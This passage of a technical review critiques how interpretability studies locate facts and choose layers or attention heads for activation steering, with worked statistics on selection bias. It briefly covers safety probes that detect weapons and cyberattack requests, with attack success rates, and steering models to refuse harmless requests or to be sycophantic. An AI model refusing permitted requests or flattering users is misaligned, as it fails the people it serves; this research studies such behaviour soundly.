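One possible defence of tracing is that the trace for a single fact is too noisy to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives some support for this. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the traced layer was 16, 12 or 20 for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and 18 or 14 for the Space Needle. Two facts don't show how common such shifts are, but if they are common, noise could explain part of the near-zero correlations.

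Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of unlearning (trying to make a model forget something), includes a controlled experiment in which information was injected at a known place. The localisation method identified this place accurately, but knowing it did not predict which intervention worked better. Such experiments are useful because the true location of a fact in an ordinary model is unknown. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, checking one localisation method against another only shows whether the two agree.

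Another reply is that tracing is the wrong method of localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares editing components found by their effect on the output with editing the MLPs that look up the fact, and reports that edits to the lookup MLPs are more robust for the same number of edited parameters. This is evidence that some kinds of localisation help, but it doesn't support using causal tracing to choose where to edit.

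Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared average tracing and editing results in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Both favoured early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success directly.

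*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 3 with images and text. Editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on fine-grained generalisation, compared with 70.9 for editing the last three layers. It scored lower on fine-grained locality, which penalises changes to other content, at 17.4 compared with 19.8. The test did not include a fixed set of middle layers, so the gain in generalisation may only show that the last three layers are a poor default.

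### What can move or create a peak

The trace also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and measures the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise.

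Noise may disturb the mechanism as well as remove information. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "John gave a book to" after a sentence about John and Mary. The heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name when the prompt was clean, but with noise they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the other name. Zhang and Nanda also restored the heads that normally guide these copying heads, which recovered the full effect when they had replaced a name but only about half when they had added noise.

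The output measure matters because equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.02 to 0.13, but raises 0.30 to 0.76. In the factual prompts with replaced subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times by the difference between the two answers' logits. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 0.03, patching such a component can lower the probability by at most 0.03.

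Many studies restore several adjacent MLP layers together because restoring a single layer has little effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. A peak "at layer 15" with a ten-layer window is therefore a joint effect of all ten layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences, and trying single layers before windows.

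Self-repair can also hide part of the effect of ablating a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer makes another increase its effect. If a head normally adds 2 units to the answer's score, and a later head adds 1.5 units more when the first is ablated, the score falls by only 0.5 units. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) therefore calls ablation an unreliable way to measure what a component does.

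Redundancy affects removal and restoration differently. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Removing just one from the clean run changes nothing, so testing each head this way misses both, but restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, removing either one loses the answer, and restoring only one does nothing. Testing in both directions can distinguish these cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews evidence that the kind of ablation changes which components appear important, and that patching effects include interactions between components.

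*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) interpreted a model's curve only if a baseline "identity" patch recovered at least 80% of cases. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed, but Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral did not. In the two models that passed, patching pointed to early layers, but the signal that the model would fail became clear only in late layers.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found roughly full recovery at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, including the earliest, and excluded the model because the result looked like an artefact. Accidentally patching every token would produce the same flat curve.

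### Choosing heads for long answers

Some studies, such as *Negative Before Positive* (2026), take their steering layer directly from the patching peak. This could plausibly work for mean differences, because they are averages of the vectors that patching adds. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), easily steered tasks, such as forming the past tense, reached perfect patching recovery at specific layers in four or five of six models. The hardest tasks had no recovery at any layer.

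Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, made a larger comparison. Their method, GCM, ranks attention heads by their effect on a whole response instead of a single answer token. It starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and the model's response to each. While the model processes the original prompt, GCM replaces one head's output z with its value from the contrasting prompt and computes

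score = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

A high score means the head makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. The responses already exist, so the ranking requires no new text or judge. A variant called attribution patching takes less compute. It estimates the effect of every head from the gradient of the score, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

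Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks: making the model refuse harmless requests, making its feedback less sycophantic, and making it answer in verse. They used 50 prompt pairs per task and three chat models, Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. They compared attention heads chosen by GCM with heads chosen by probe accuracy and with random heads. A third variant scored each head by the effect of setting its output to zero.

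For each ranking, they tried 12 fractions of the heads, from 1% to 100%, and 10 steering strengths. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest score for the concept, relevance and fluency. The table averages their results for each steering method over models, tasks and settings.

| How the heads were chosen | Adding the mean difference | Substituting the mean activation | Trained edit | All three |
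|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Heads chosen by patching clearly outperformed heads chosen by probes only when the edit added a mean difference. With that edit, they did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, all except refusal in OLMo. With the other two kinds of edit, their average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.03. When the edit substituted the mean activation to produce verse in Qwen, the probe-selected heads did much better, at 0.45 compared with 0.20. The small advantage for trained edits fits Wang and Veitch's finding that training can make many different heads effective.

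GCM's advantage over probes may not come only from measuring causes, because GCM also scored the whole response, while the probes used just the final token of each prompt and response. Setting heads to zero is also a causal test on the whole response, but it did no better overall than choosing heads at random. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, whereas replacing it with its value under the contrasting prompt isolates what differs between the two prompts.

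Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that patching beat both baselines with p < 0.001, based on 3,240 paired settings. These settings reuse the same prompts at neighbouring strengths and shares of heads, so they are not independent. The 27 combinations of model, task and steering method better indicate how much evidence there is.

The averages also include many settings that nobody would use. The best GCM setting with mean differences and fewer than 10% of the heads reached at least 94% success in eight of the nine model-task combinations, but the researchers tested it on the same 50 prompts per task that they had used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On new datasets, success was 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

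Choosing heads may not be necessary for every concept. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of heads achieved 100% success. For some models and tasks, adding an unscaled vector to all heads at once worked about as well as steering selected ones, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. Steering all heads also lowered MMLU accuracy very little, while steering the smallest sets of heads found by GCM tended to cause the largest losses. Steering all heads at low strength is therefore a useful baseline that requires no tracing.

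## Rules that pick a layer without trying every one

Testing a steering vector at every layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 runs, which most researchers can afford. Searching for a set of layers is harder, because the number of ways to choose K layers out of L is

L! / (K! · (L − K)!)

A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers and 4,960 possible sets of three, and testing several steering strengths adds to the number of trials. Some researchers therefore rank layers by a score computed from activations they have already recorded for the steering vector.

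A rule saves fewer runs when compared with a greedy search, which also avoids most of the tests. A greedy search finds the best single layer, keeps it, and then looks for the best layer to add. Choosing three layers out of 32 this way takes 32 + 31 + 30 = 93 runs. Both a greedy search and a rule that scores each layer separately can miss layers that only work well together.

### Thresholds on separability

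The simplest rules keep every layer that passes a test. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use each layer's mean difference as a classifier for the target behaviour and compute its F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positive examples that the classifier detects, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. They steer at every layer where F1 is above 0.7. At each one, they add as much of the vector as they can while keeping the activation within the normal range for examples that show the behaviour.

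An F1 threshold of 0.7 can be very easy to pass. A classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples are positive, and 0.75 if 60% are. Vogels and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model already shows the behaviour, so the two groups may well differ in size.

They also measure F1 on the same examples they used to compute the vector. This inflates the score, so a layer with no information about the behaviour could pass. For example, if the activations are pure noise with equal variance in 100 dimensions and each group has 100 examples, the mean difference would still classify about 76% of those examples correctly, because each example pulls its own group's average slightly towards itself.

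Vogels and colleagues tried other thresholds on Gemma-2-2B with five datasets and found that steering became less effective above about 0.8. They explain that a strict threshold leaves too few places to steer. But changing the threshold changes both the number of layers steered and their quality, so the experiment doesn't show that layers with a high F1 are better. Steering an equal number of randomly chosen layers would test this.

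*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a similar rule but avoids the inflated score by skipping layers where a probe's accuracy on separate validation data is too low. Skipping them avoided some unnecessary edits without reducing the overall success of steering.

*Selective Steering* (2026) looks at the sign of each group's average instead. If m₊ and m₋ are the projections of the two averages onto a direction, it keeps the layers where

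m₊ · m₋ < 0

Whether a layer passes depends on where zero lies as well as on how far apart the groups are. A layer with projections of −2 and 2 passes, while one with projections of 5 and 9 fails, although the gap is 4 in both cases. Depending on zero makes more sense for the method in *Selective Steering*, which rotates activations around the origin, than it would for adding a vector.

CogSteer, a method from 2024, chooses a layer by correlating each layer's activations with people's eye movements as they read. The eye movements contain no information about the behaviour the researcher wants to change, so they can at most identify a generally useful part of the network.

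### Discriminability, consistency and spread

A ranking lets the researcher decide how many layers to steer. Sun, Peng and colleagues proposed one in 2025 under the name LayerNavigator. It starts from pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and standardises each coordinate over all activations at the layer. The score for a layer is then

S = D + C

D is the layer's discriminability. With v for the steering direction, B for the scatter between the two group averages along v, and W for the scatter within the groups along v,

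D = B / (B + W)

For groups of equal size, this equals d′² / (d′² + 4), where d′ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Apart from the standardisation, ranking layers by D is therefore the same as ranking them by the d′ that Hundia and colleagues used. It has the same weakness, because separability is only loosely related to the effect of steering.

C is the consistency. Writing δ_i for the difference between the two activations in pair i,

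C = average of cos(δ_i, v)

C is high if all the differences point in nearly the same direction, regardless of their lengths.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose to score the spread of the differences instead. They treat each δ_i as a point and find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points. The score is the total length of these lines:

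s = Σ length(e), over all edges e of the tree

The TopoSteer method selects the layers with the longest trees. A variant first scales every difference to length 1, so that only the directions matter.

The scores can disagree even in a small example. Suppose there are three pairs, with differences that have two coordinates and are already standardised. The differences are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1) at layer P, and (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0) at layer Q. Both layers have the same mean-difference vector, (3, 0). D also depends on the individual activations, so assume that the two activations in each pair are δ/2 and −δ/2, where δ is their difference.

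| Score | Layer P | Layer Q | Preferred layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, D | 1 | 0.77 | P |
| Consistency, C | 0.97 | 1 | Q |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.97 | 1.77 | P |
| Tree length | 2 | 4 | Q |
| Tree length, differences scaled to length 1 | 0.64 | 0 | P |

At P, the differences vary only at right angles to v, so the groups don't overlap along v and D is 1. At Q, the differences all point the same way but vary in length, which lowers D and raises C to its maximum. The tree is twice as long at Q because neighbouring points are 2 apart instead of 1. Scaling each difference to length 1 makes the three points at Q coincide, so the tree there has length 0 and the two versions of TopoSteer choose different layers.

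### Whether spread should favour a layer

Mean-difference steering adds the same vector to every prompt. At P, the vector (3, 0) is close to the difference in each pair. At Q, it is three times the difference in the first pair and 60% of the difference in the last. If these differences indicate how far each prompt has to move, one vector suits the prompts much better at P than at Q, which is a reason to prefer less spread.

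The main theorem in *TOPOSTEER* doesn't answer this objection. It keeps the group averages fixed and multiplies every activation's deviation from its group average by σ. The tree length is then multiplied by σ as well, while

D = B / (B + σ²·W)

falls as σ grows. This proves that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but not that the order by tree length is the better one for steering.

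In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues use the opposite standard. They consider a layer where the differences form two separate groups, so that their mean lies in the empty space between the groups and represents neither. They argue that a good measure should score such a layer lower than one with a single compact group. In their simulation, tree length scored the two-group layer higher once the classes were far enough apart, if the points within each of the two groups were as spread out as those in the single group.

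They also recommend checking what share of the tree's length comes from its longest edge, because a long edge can reveal such a split. But the answer format already splits their data. Each pair consists of a question followed by "Yes" or "No", and the answer that matches the behaviour is "Yes" for half of the questions. At all 32 layers of Llama-8B, the longest edge separated these two halves, with 350 pairs on each side. The check would therefore have to distinguish a split caused by the answer format from one that matters for steering.

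The answer format may also explain why tree length is a useful score. In the first layers, the activation at "Yes" or "No" hardly depends on the question, so almost every difference is close to either "Yes" minus "No" or the reverse. The tree is short, apart from one edge between these two groups, and the mean difference is close to zero because the groups cancel. Deeper in the network, attention has brought in information about the question, so the differences vary from one pair to the next. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the two groups are nearly single points at layer 0 and expand with depth.

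They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a short tree is a sign that the layer has not yet combined the question with the answer. That is a good reason to exclude early layers, but not to prefer the later layer with the longest tree.

Standardisation makes the comparison between later layers harder to interpret. Dividing each coordinate by its overall standard deviation shrinks the differences more at layers where the groups are far apart, because this distance is part of the overall variation. If the groups are d′ standard deviations apart in every coordinate, the tree length becomes

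s = s₀ / √(1 + d′²/4)

where s₀ is the length after dividing by the standard deviation within the groups. With d′ = 2, the tree is 29% shorter than s₀. A layer can thus rank lower only because its classes are better separated. Nguyen and colleagues point out that s₀ is available at no extra cost, but they leave comparing the two rankings to future work.

### The rules on five models

Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules on six persona tasks, such as conscientiousness and self-awareness. They used about 700 pairs per task to compute the vectors and scores, and tested on 100 other questions. At each selected layer, they added that layer's mean difference with a coefficient of 1. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour when they steered one layer.

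| Selection rule | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.73% | 77.62% | 64.26% | 85.24% | 82.68% |
| Random layer from the middle third | 70.46% | 80.04% | 63.88% | 85.58% | 83.10% |
| Discriminability alone | 72.79% | 79.73% | 61.12% | 85.91% | 82.78% |
| LayerNavigator | 73.79% | 81.26% | 64.30% | 85.60% | 83.42% |
| Tree length | 72.79% | 83.44% | 64.86% | 85.84% | 83.24% |
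| Tree length, unit vectors | 72.79% | 82.70% | 71.77% | 85.72% | 83.23% |

Choosing a layer by discriminability alone did no better on average than picking one at random from the middle third of the network. LayerNavigator was about 1.1 points better than random, and tree length about 1.4. These averages are uncertain because the random baseline used only one choice per task, but they show that a rule should have to beat a randomly chosen middle layer as well as the unsteered model.

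The results for the two largest Qwen models provide little evidence about the rules. In Qwen-7B, steering raised the probability by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the results for all five rules were within 0.33 points of one another. If the probabilities vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 600 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing rules on the same questions reduces this error, but the paper's table has no confidence intervals, so the order of the rules in Qwen-7B is best ignored.

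Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers at once, bringing the total to 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. They report that TopoSteer won 10, tied 1 and lost 4. This counts the better of TopoSteer's two versions in each comparison, though the unit-vector version alone has the same record. The version that uses plain tree length, the score the paper defines and analyses, won 7, tied 1 and lost 7, and it beat LayerNavigator by less than 0.1 points on average.

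The paper's objection to LayerNavigator is that its consistency term ignores the lengths of the differences, yet the version with the better results ignores them too. This unit-vector version gives high scores to layers where the differences point in many directions, so it comes close to rewarding inconsistency, while LayerNavigator rewards consistency.

Most of its advantage also comes from one model. It beat LayerNavigator by an average of 11.5 points in Qwen-3B, compared with 0.5 points in the other four models. When choosing a single layer in Qwen-3B, it picked the last one in all six tasks, so always steering the last layer would have produced the same 71.77%.

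This gain, like Wang and Koehn's at the last layer, may come only from a shifted threshold between the two answers. Adding a tuned constant to the score for "Yes" would test this.

The coefficient is another problem. With three layers and the conscientiousness task in Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator selected layers 21, 22 and 23, and the probability of the matching answer fell from 69.4% to 51.6%, close to chance. Perplexity rose from 5.1 to 9.7. The plain tree length selected the same three layers and did equally badly. Mean differences at neighbouring layers overlap, so adding all three in full may have made too large an edit. The experiment used only one coefficient, so it can't show whether the edit was too large or the layers were poorly chosen.

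The scores also describe the model before any steering, but an edit at one layer changes the activations at later ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried adding layers one at a time and recomputing the vectors and scores after each edit. This didn't help the plain tree length, which averaged 79.1% over the five models with two layers, compared with 79.3% when they chose both layers at once.

No single topological score did best for every model and task either. Nguyen and colleagues tried many others, including some based on loops in the data and other measures of distance. When they used the test results to pick the best score for each model and task, they matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4 points on average. They present this as an upper bound, since a researcher wouldn't normally have the test results when choosing a score.

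A score can also guide a search over layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes an alignment score for each layer before any steering and uses it to decide which layers to try first. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high scores, provided the steering strength was right. The score uses activations at the end of the prompt, which indicated useful layers more clearly, while the steering vector comes from activations averaged over the response. The best activations for choosing a layer may therefore differ from the best ones for computing the vector.

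### A different layer for each prompt

Each of these rules chooses one set of layers for all prompts in a task. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) asked whether the best layer depends on the prompt. They used contrastive activation addition on 13 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with 1,000 questions per dataset.

For each question, they steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

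m = log p(intended answer) − log p(other answer)

They then fitted a straight line to m against the multiplier. The slope of this line is the question's steerability. A slope of 1.5, for example, means that raising the multiplier by 1 adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the intended answer.

The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, which has 40. Steering every question at its own best layer would raise the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because finding the best layer for a question requires testing all of them on that question. The best of 32 layers will also always look at least as good as a fixed one, even if the differences are unpredictable.

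Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the prompt's embedding, a vector computed by a separate model to represent the prompt's meaning. The next table compares the predicted layers with the best fixed layer on new questions. "Learned vectors" are steering vectors that another small network predicts for each prompt.

| Model and steering vector | Slope, fixed layer | Slope, predicted layer | Share of questions with a positive slope |
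|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean difference | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% → 85% |
| Llama, learned vectors | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% → 92% |
| Qwen, mean difference | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% → 85% |
| Qwen, learned vectors | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% → 92% |

With mean differences, using the predicted layer raised the slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the respective ceilings. Keeping the layer fixed and changing the vector for each prompt raised it more, by 67% and 26%. A researcher who can adapt only one of the two should probably choose the vector.

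The gain from predicting the layer is still good evidence that the prompt contains useful information. The fixed layer has the highest average slope, so a rule that ignores the prompt could hardly beat it. The gain also remained on prompts with added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, even though the predictor was not retrained.

The predictor may have learned which letter is the intended answer, rather than where the model represents the behaviour. Suppose steering at layer 10 adds 1.2 to the log-odds of the intended answer and 0.8 to the log-odds of "A", while steering at layer 20 adds the same 1.2 but subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds of "A". The slopes at layers 10 and 20 are then 2.0 and 0.4 when "A" is the intended answer, and 0.4 and 2.0 when "B" is. With equal numbers of both, either fixed layer averages 1.2, while choosing the layer by the intended letter gives 2.0,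 a gain of 67%. A predictor could achieve this by identifying which option describes the behaviour, even if the model represents the behaviour at the same depth for every prompt. Swapping the two options in each question and checking whether the best layer stays the same would test for this.

Results on free text partly address the concern, because those answers have no letters. For safety in Llama, with mean differences, the slope rose from −0.05 to 0.86, so a vector that had slightly reduced safety on average began to increase it. For truthfulness it rose from 0.715 to 0.830, but the paper gives the same two figures for Qwen, so one of the rows may be a mistake. The free-text slope also sums log-probabilities over all of a response's tokens, so its size depends on the length of the answers.

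Training the predictor still requires a layer sweep, because its labels come from one. In Llama, each question takes 193 forward passes (six non-zero multipliers at each of 32 layers, plus one unsteered run), so the 400 training questions for each behaviour take 77,200. Gadgil and colleagues argue that this takes no more compute than choosing a fixed layer, which also requires a sweep. But choosing a fixed layer only requires a reliable average across questions, and Panickssery and colleagues used 50 questions per behaviour. With that many questions, the same sweep would take 9,650 passes.

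Even so, a rule may save too little time to be worth using. Nguyen and colleagues compared the plain tree length with the method from *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering*, which measures every layer's effect on 200 labelled questions per task and then trains a predictor for several layers. The full evaluation on six tasks took an average of 15.9 minutes per model with that method and 8.4 with tree length. The probability of the matching answer was 81.3% with that method and 78.9% with tree length. The unit-vector version would have averaged about 81.5% in the same settings, but only because of Qwen-3B. On the other four models, it was behind the method that tests every layer by an average of 1.6 points.

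## How published studies justify their layer

Published studies give five main reasons for their choice of layer: a sweep on held-out data, a fixed relative depth, the choice made in an earlier paper, the availability of a sparse autoencoder, or the strongest result. Choosing the layer with the strongest result can inflate the reported score unless researchers measure it again on new data. Fixing the layer in advance avoids this problem, but the layer may be a poor one.

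### Sweeps and fixed depths

Raj, in a steering sweep, and Mrykhin and Malykh, in a probe sweep, chose the layer on one set of questions and reported results on another. This is the best of the five reasons, because the reported score did not influence the choice.

Cross-validation gives only part of this protection. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trains probes at every layer to detect harmful answers from fine-tuned models. It splits the examples into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and averages the AUROC over all five rotations. Each probe is tested on examples it wasn't trained on, so the score at any one layer is fair. But the highest score across layers is likely to be too high, because the same five tests are used to choose the best layer and to score it. Choosing the layer using only the four training parts of each rotation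 would avoid this.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) sweeps the layers of each model to choose one for its later experiments. Accuracy at classifying 14 categories of harm varied by about 3 points between layers of the same model and by about 8 points between models. Later layers were better in the instruction-tuned models, so the paper uses the last layer of each model, which is layer 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 28 in Qwen2-1.5B. Choosing a different layer would have lowered accuracy only slightly. The paper also suggests that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers, but the comparison relies on a single base model, which showed no trend.

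Choosing a layer at a fixed depth avoids a sweep. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probes use one layer from the middle of the model, and the paper gives no further reason for that choice. This gap is minor for a deployed detector, because the tests measure its performance at the chosen layer, and a mediocre layer only lowers accuracy somewhat. It would matter more in a study that claims a concept can't be detected or steered, because another layer might have worked.

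### Layers copied from earlier work

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) propose a steering method that varies the strength from token to token, imitating how a prompt instruction changes the activations. For single-layer edits, they took most of their layers from two earlier papers. They steered persona traits at the layers Chen, Arditi and colleagues had found most effective in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and format and language instructions at the layers that had worked best for an older steering method by Stolfo and colleagues.

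| Target | Model | Steered layer, counted from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evil, sycophantic, hallucinating | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 |
| Evil, sycophantic | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 |
| Hallucinating | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 |
| Evil, sycophantic, hallucinating | Llama-3.2-3B | 16 of 28 |
| 26 format and language instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 9 to 39 of 42 |

In Gemma, 15 of the 26 instructions use layer 21, exactly halfway through the model, although the full range, from layer 9 to layer 39, suggests that the best layer depends heavily on the instruction. More than half of the instructions in each of the other three models also use the exact middle layer. These choices look more like a default than the result of many separate sweeps, so they are weak evidence that steering works best in the middle.

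A copied layer favours the method it was originally tuned for. This makes the main comparison on format instructions more convincing, because models followed 55% to 66% of them with the new method and 20% to 39% with its competitor, even though the layers were chosen for the competitor. Copying the layer also makes failures harder to interpret. A trained vector of constant strength hardly improved on no steering in three of the four models, but it might have done better at another layer or with a tuned strength.

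Copying layers from an earlier study can also carry over selection bias. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned other settings on two traits, apathetic and humorous, and tested on the three in the table. But they took the layers for those three from a study of the same traits, where the layers had been chosen for their strong effect. The bias probably matters little for ranking single-layer methods, since they all used the same layers, but it matters more for the absolute scores.

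No earlier study had chosen a layer for Llama-3.2-3B, and Heyman and Vandeputte give no reason for using layer 16. They do offer some support for the persona layers in general, having measured how much a trait instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the steered layer was the last one with a large contribution or the one after it. This is weaker evidence than 8 matches in 9 independent cases would be, because the curves for the three traits were very similar within each model, and Chen and colleagues had not chosen the layer for Llama-3.2-3B. The pattern could still lead to a selection rule that takes little compute, if someone tests it on models whose best layer is not yet known.

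### Layers with an available autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder provides many ready-made directions, but training one for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use ones that others have released. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used released autoencoders to push five models off topic and measured how often each model corrected itself partway through its answer. They aimed to steer at about 60% of each model's depth.

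| Model | Autoencoder's layer | Steered layer | Relative depth of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 33 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 16 | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 26 | 62% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 22 | 48% |

For Gemma-2-27B, autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. McKenzie and colleagues ran all their experiments at layers 22 and 34, then kept layer 22 because it showed more of the effect. For Llama-3.3-70B, the autoencoder's own layer was close to the target depth, but they added its directions at layer 33, where the results were better and easier to interpret.

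They warn that this "post-hoc layer selection based on favorable outcomes could introduce bias". They add that they chose layer 33 before their main ablation experiments, so the ablation results can't have influenced the choice. The rate of self-correction could still have influenced it.

Chance probably adds very little to the result for Gemma-2-27B. The model corrected itself in less than 1% of about 4,900 answers, so the standard error is at most about 0.14 percentage points if the answers are independent. Choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good layers adds 0.56 standard errors on average, or less than 0.1 points. The same calculation isn't possible for Llama-3.3-70B because the paper doesn't state how many layers the researchers tried.

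A real difference between layers is the greater concern. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an earlier edit leaves more of the network to correct the disturbance. If so, depth affects the behaviour they compare across models. In Llama-3.3-70B, 47 layers follow the edited one, compared with 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between the models could come from their size or from the depth of the edit. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13, which is also at 41% of depth, would help separate the two, although it would need a direction that works at that layer.

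A direction computed at layer 50 may not represent the same concept at layer 33. McKenzie and colleagues also computed vectors at layer 33 from Wikipedia articles, and these produced almost the same rate of self-correction, so a mismatch between the layers probably doesn't explain the result. Both experiments edited layer 33, so they don't show what would have happened at other layers.

They controlled for strength by adjusting the size of the edit for each direction until the model's first attempts averaged a score of about 30 out of 100.

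### Using every layer

Researchers can avoid choosing a layer by giving the probe all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input to its linear probe is the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and more succeeded against probes that used fewer layers.

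The extra layers cost little compute, because the model calculates their activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe takes

2 · 46 · 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe also has 46 times as many weights as a single-layer one, however, so it needs many more labels, as Wu and Wei's all-layer probe did. A company that can generate training examples automatically can meet that requirement more easily than a researcher with a few hundred labels.

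Kramár and colleagues did not test all-layer probes and list this as a limitation. Their results suggest that how a probe combines tokens deserves at least as much attention as the choice of layer. Changing the probe's design, including how it combines tokens, lowered their weighted test error from 0.064 to 0.025 without changing the layer. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) lets the probe learn how to combine both tokens and layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the F1 score for detecting toxic conversations from 73.5% with simple pooling to 84.5%, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the layers.

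Steering at every layer can also help. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained one constant vector for a single layer, its average trait score was between 49 and 57 out of 100 in three models. Vectors trained jointly for all layers scored between 84 and 96 at the same level of coherence. For trained vectors, steering at only one layer may therefore weaken the effect more than choosing a slightly wrong layer. Joint training also adjusts each vector to the others, so the result doesn't apply to adding a separate mean difference at every layer.

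### How much the best of 32 layers inflates a score

Suppose steering has the same true success rate, 60%, at all 32 layers of a model, and a researcher tests each layer on 200 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

s = √(0.6 · 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed measurements lies about 2.07 standard errors above their common mean on average. The researcher would therefore report about 67% for a layer that is no better than the others. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, because every layer answers the same prompts, the average inflation falls to

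2.07 · s · √(1 − ρ)

| Prompts per layer | Standard error | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 14.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 800 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

Trying eight strengths at each of 32 layers makes 256 combinations, and the best of 256 independent measurements is about 2.8 standard errors too high. With 200 prompts, that is almost 10 percentage points. Significance tests have the same problem. If steering has no effect at any layer, the chance that at least one of 32 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

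The inflation is smaller when one layer really is much better than the rest, because noise then rarely determines which layer scores highest. The table therefore understates the reliability of a layer sweep with a clear peak, but is about right for one with a flat top.

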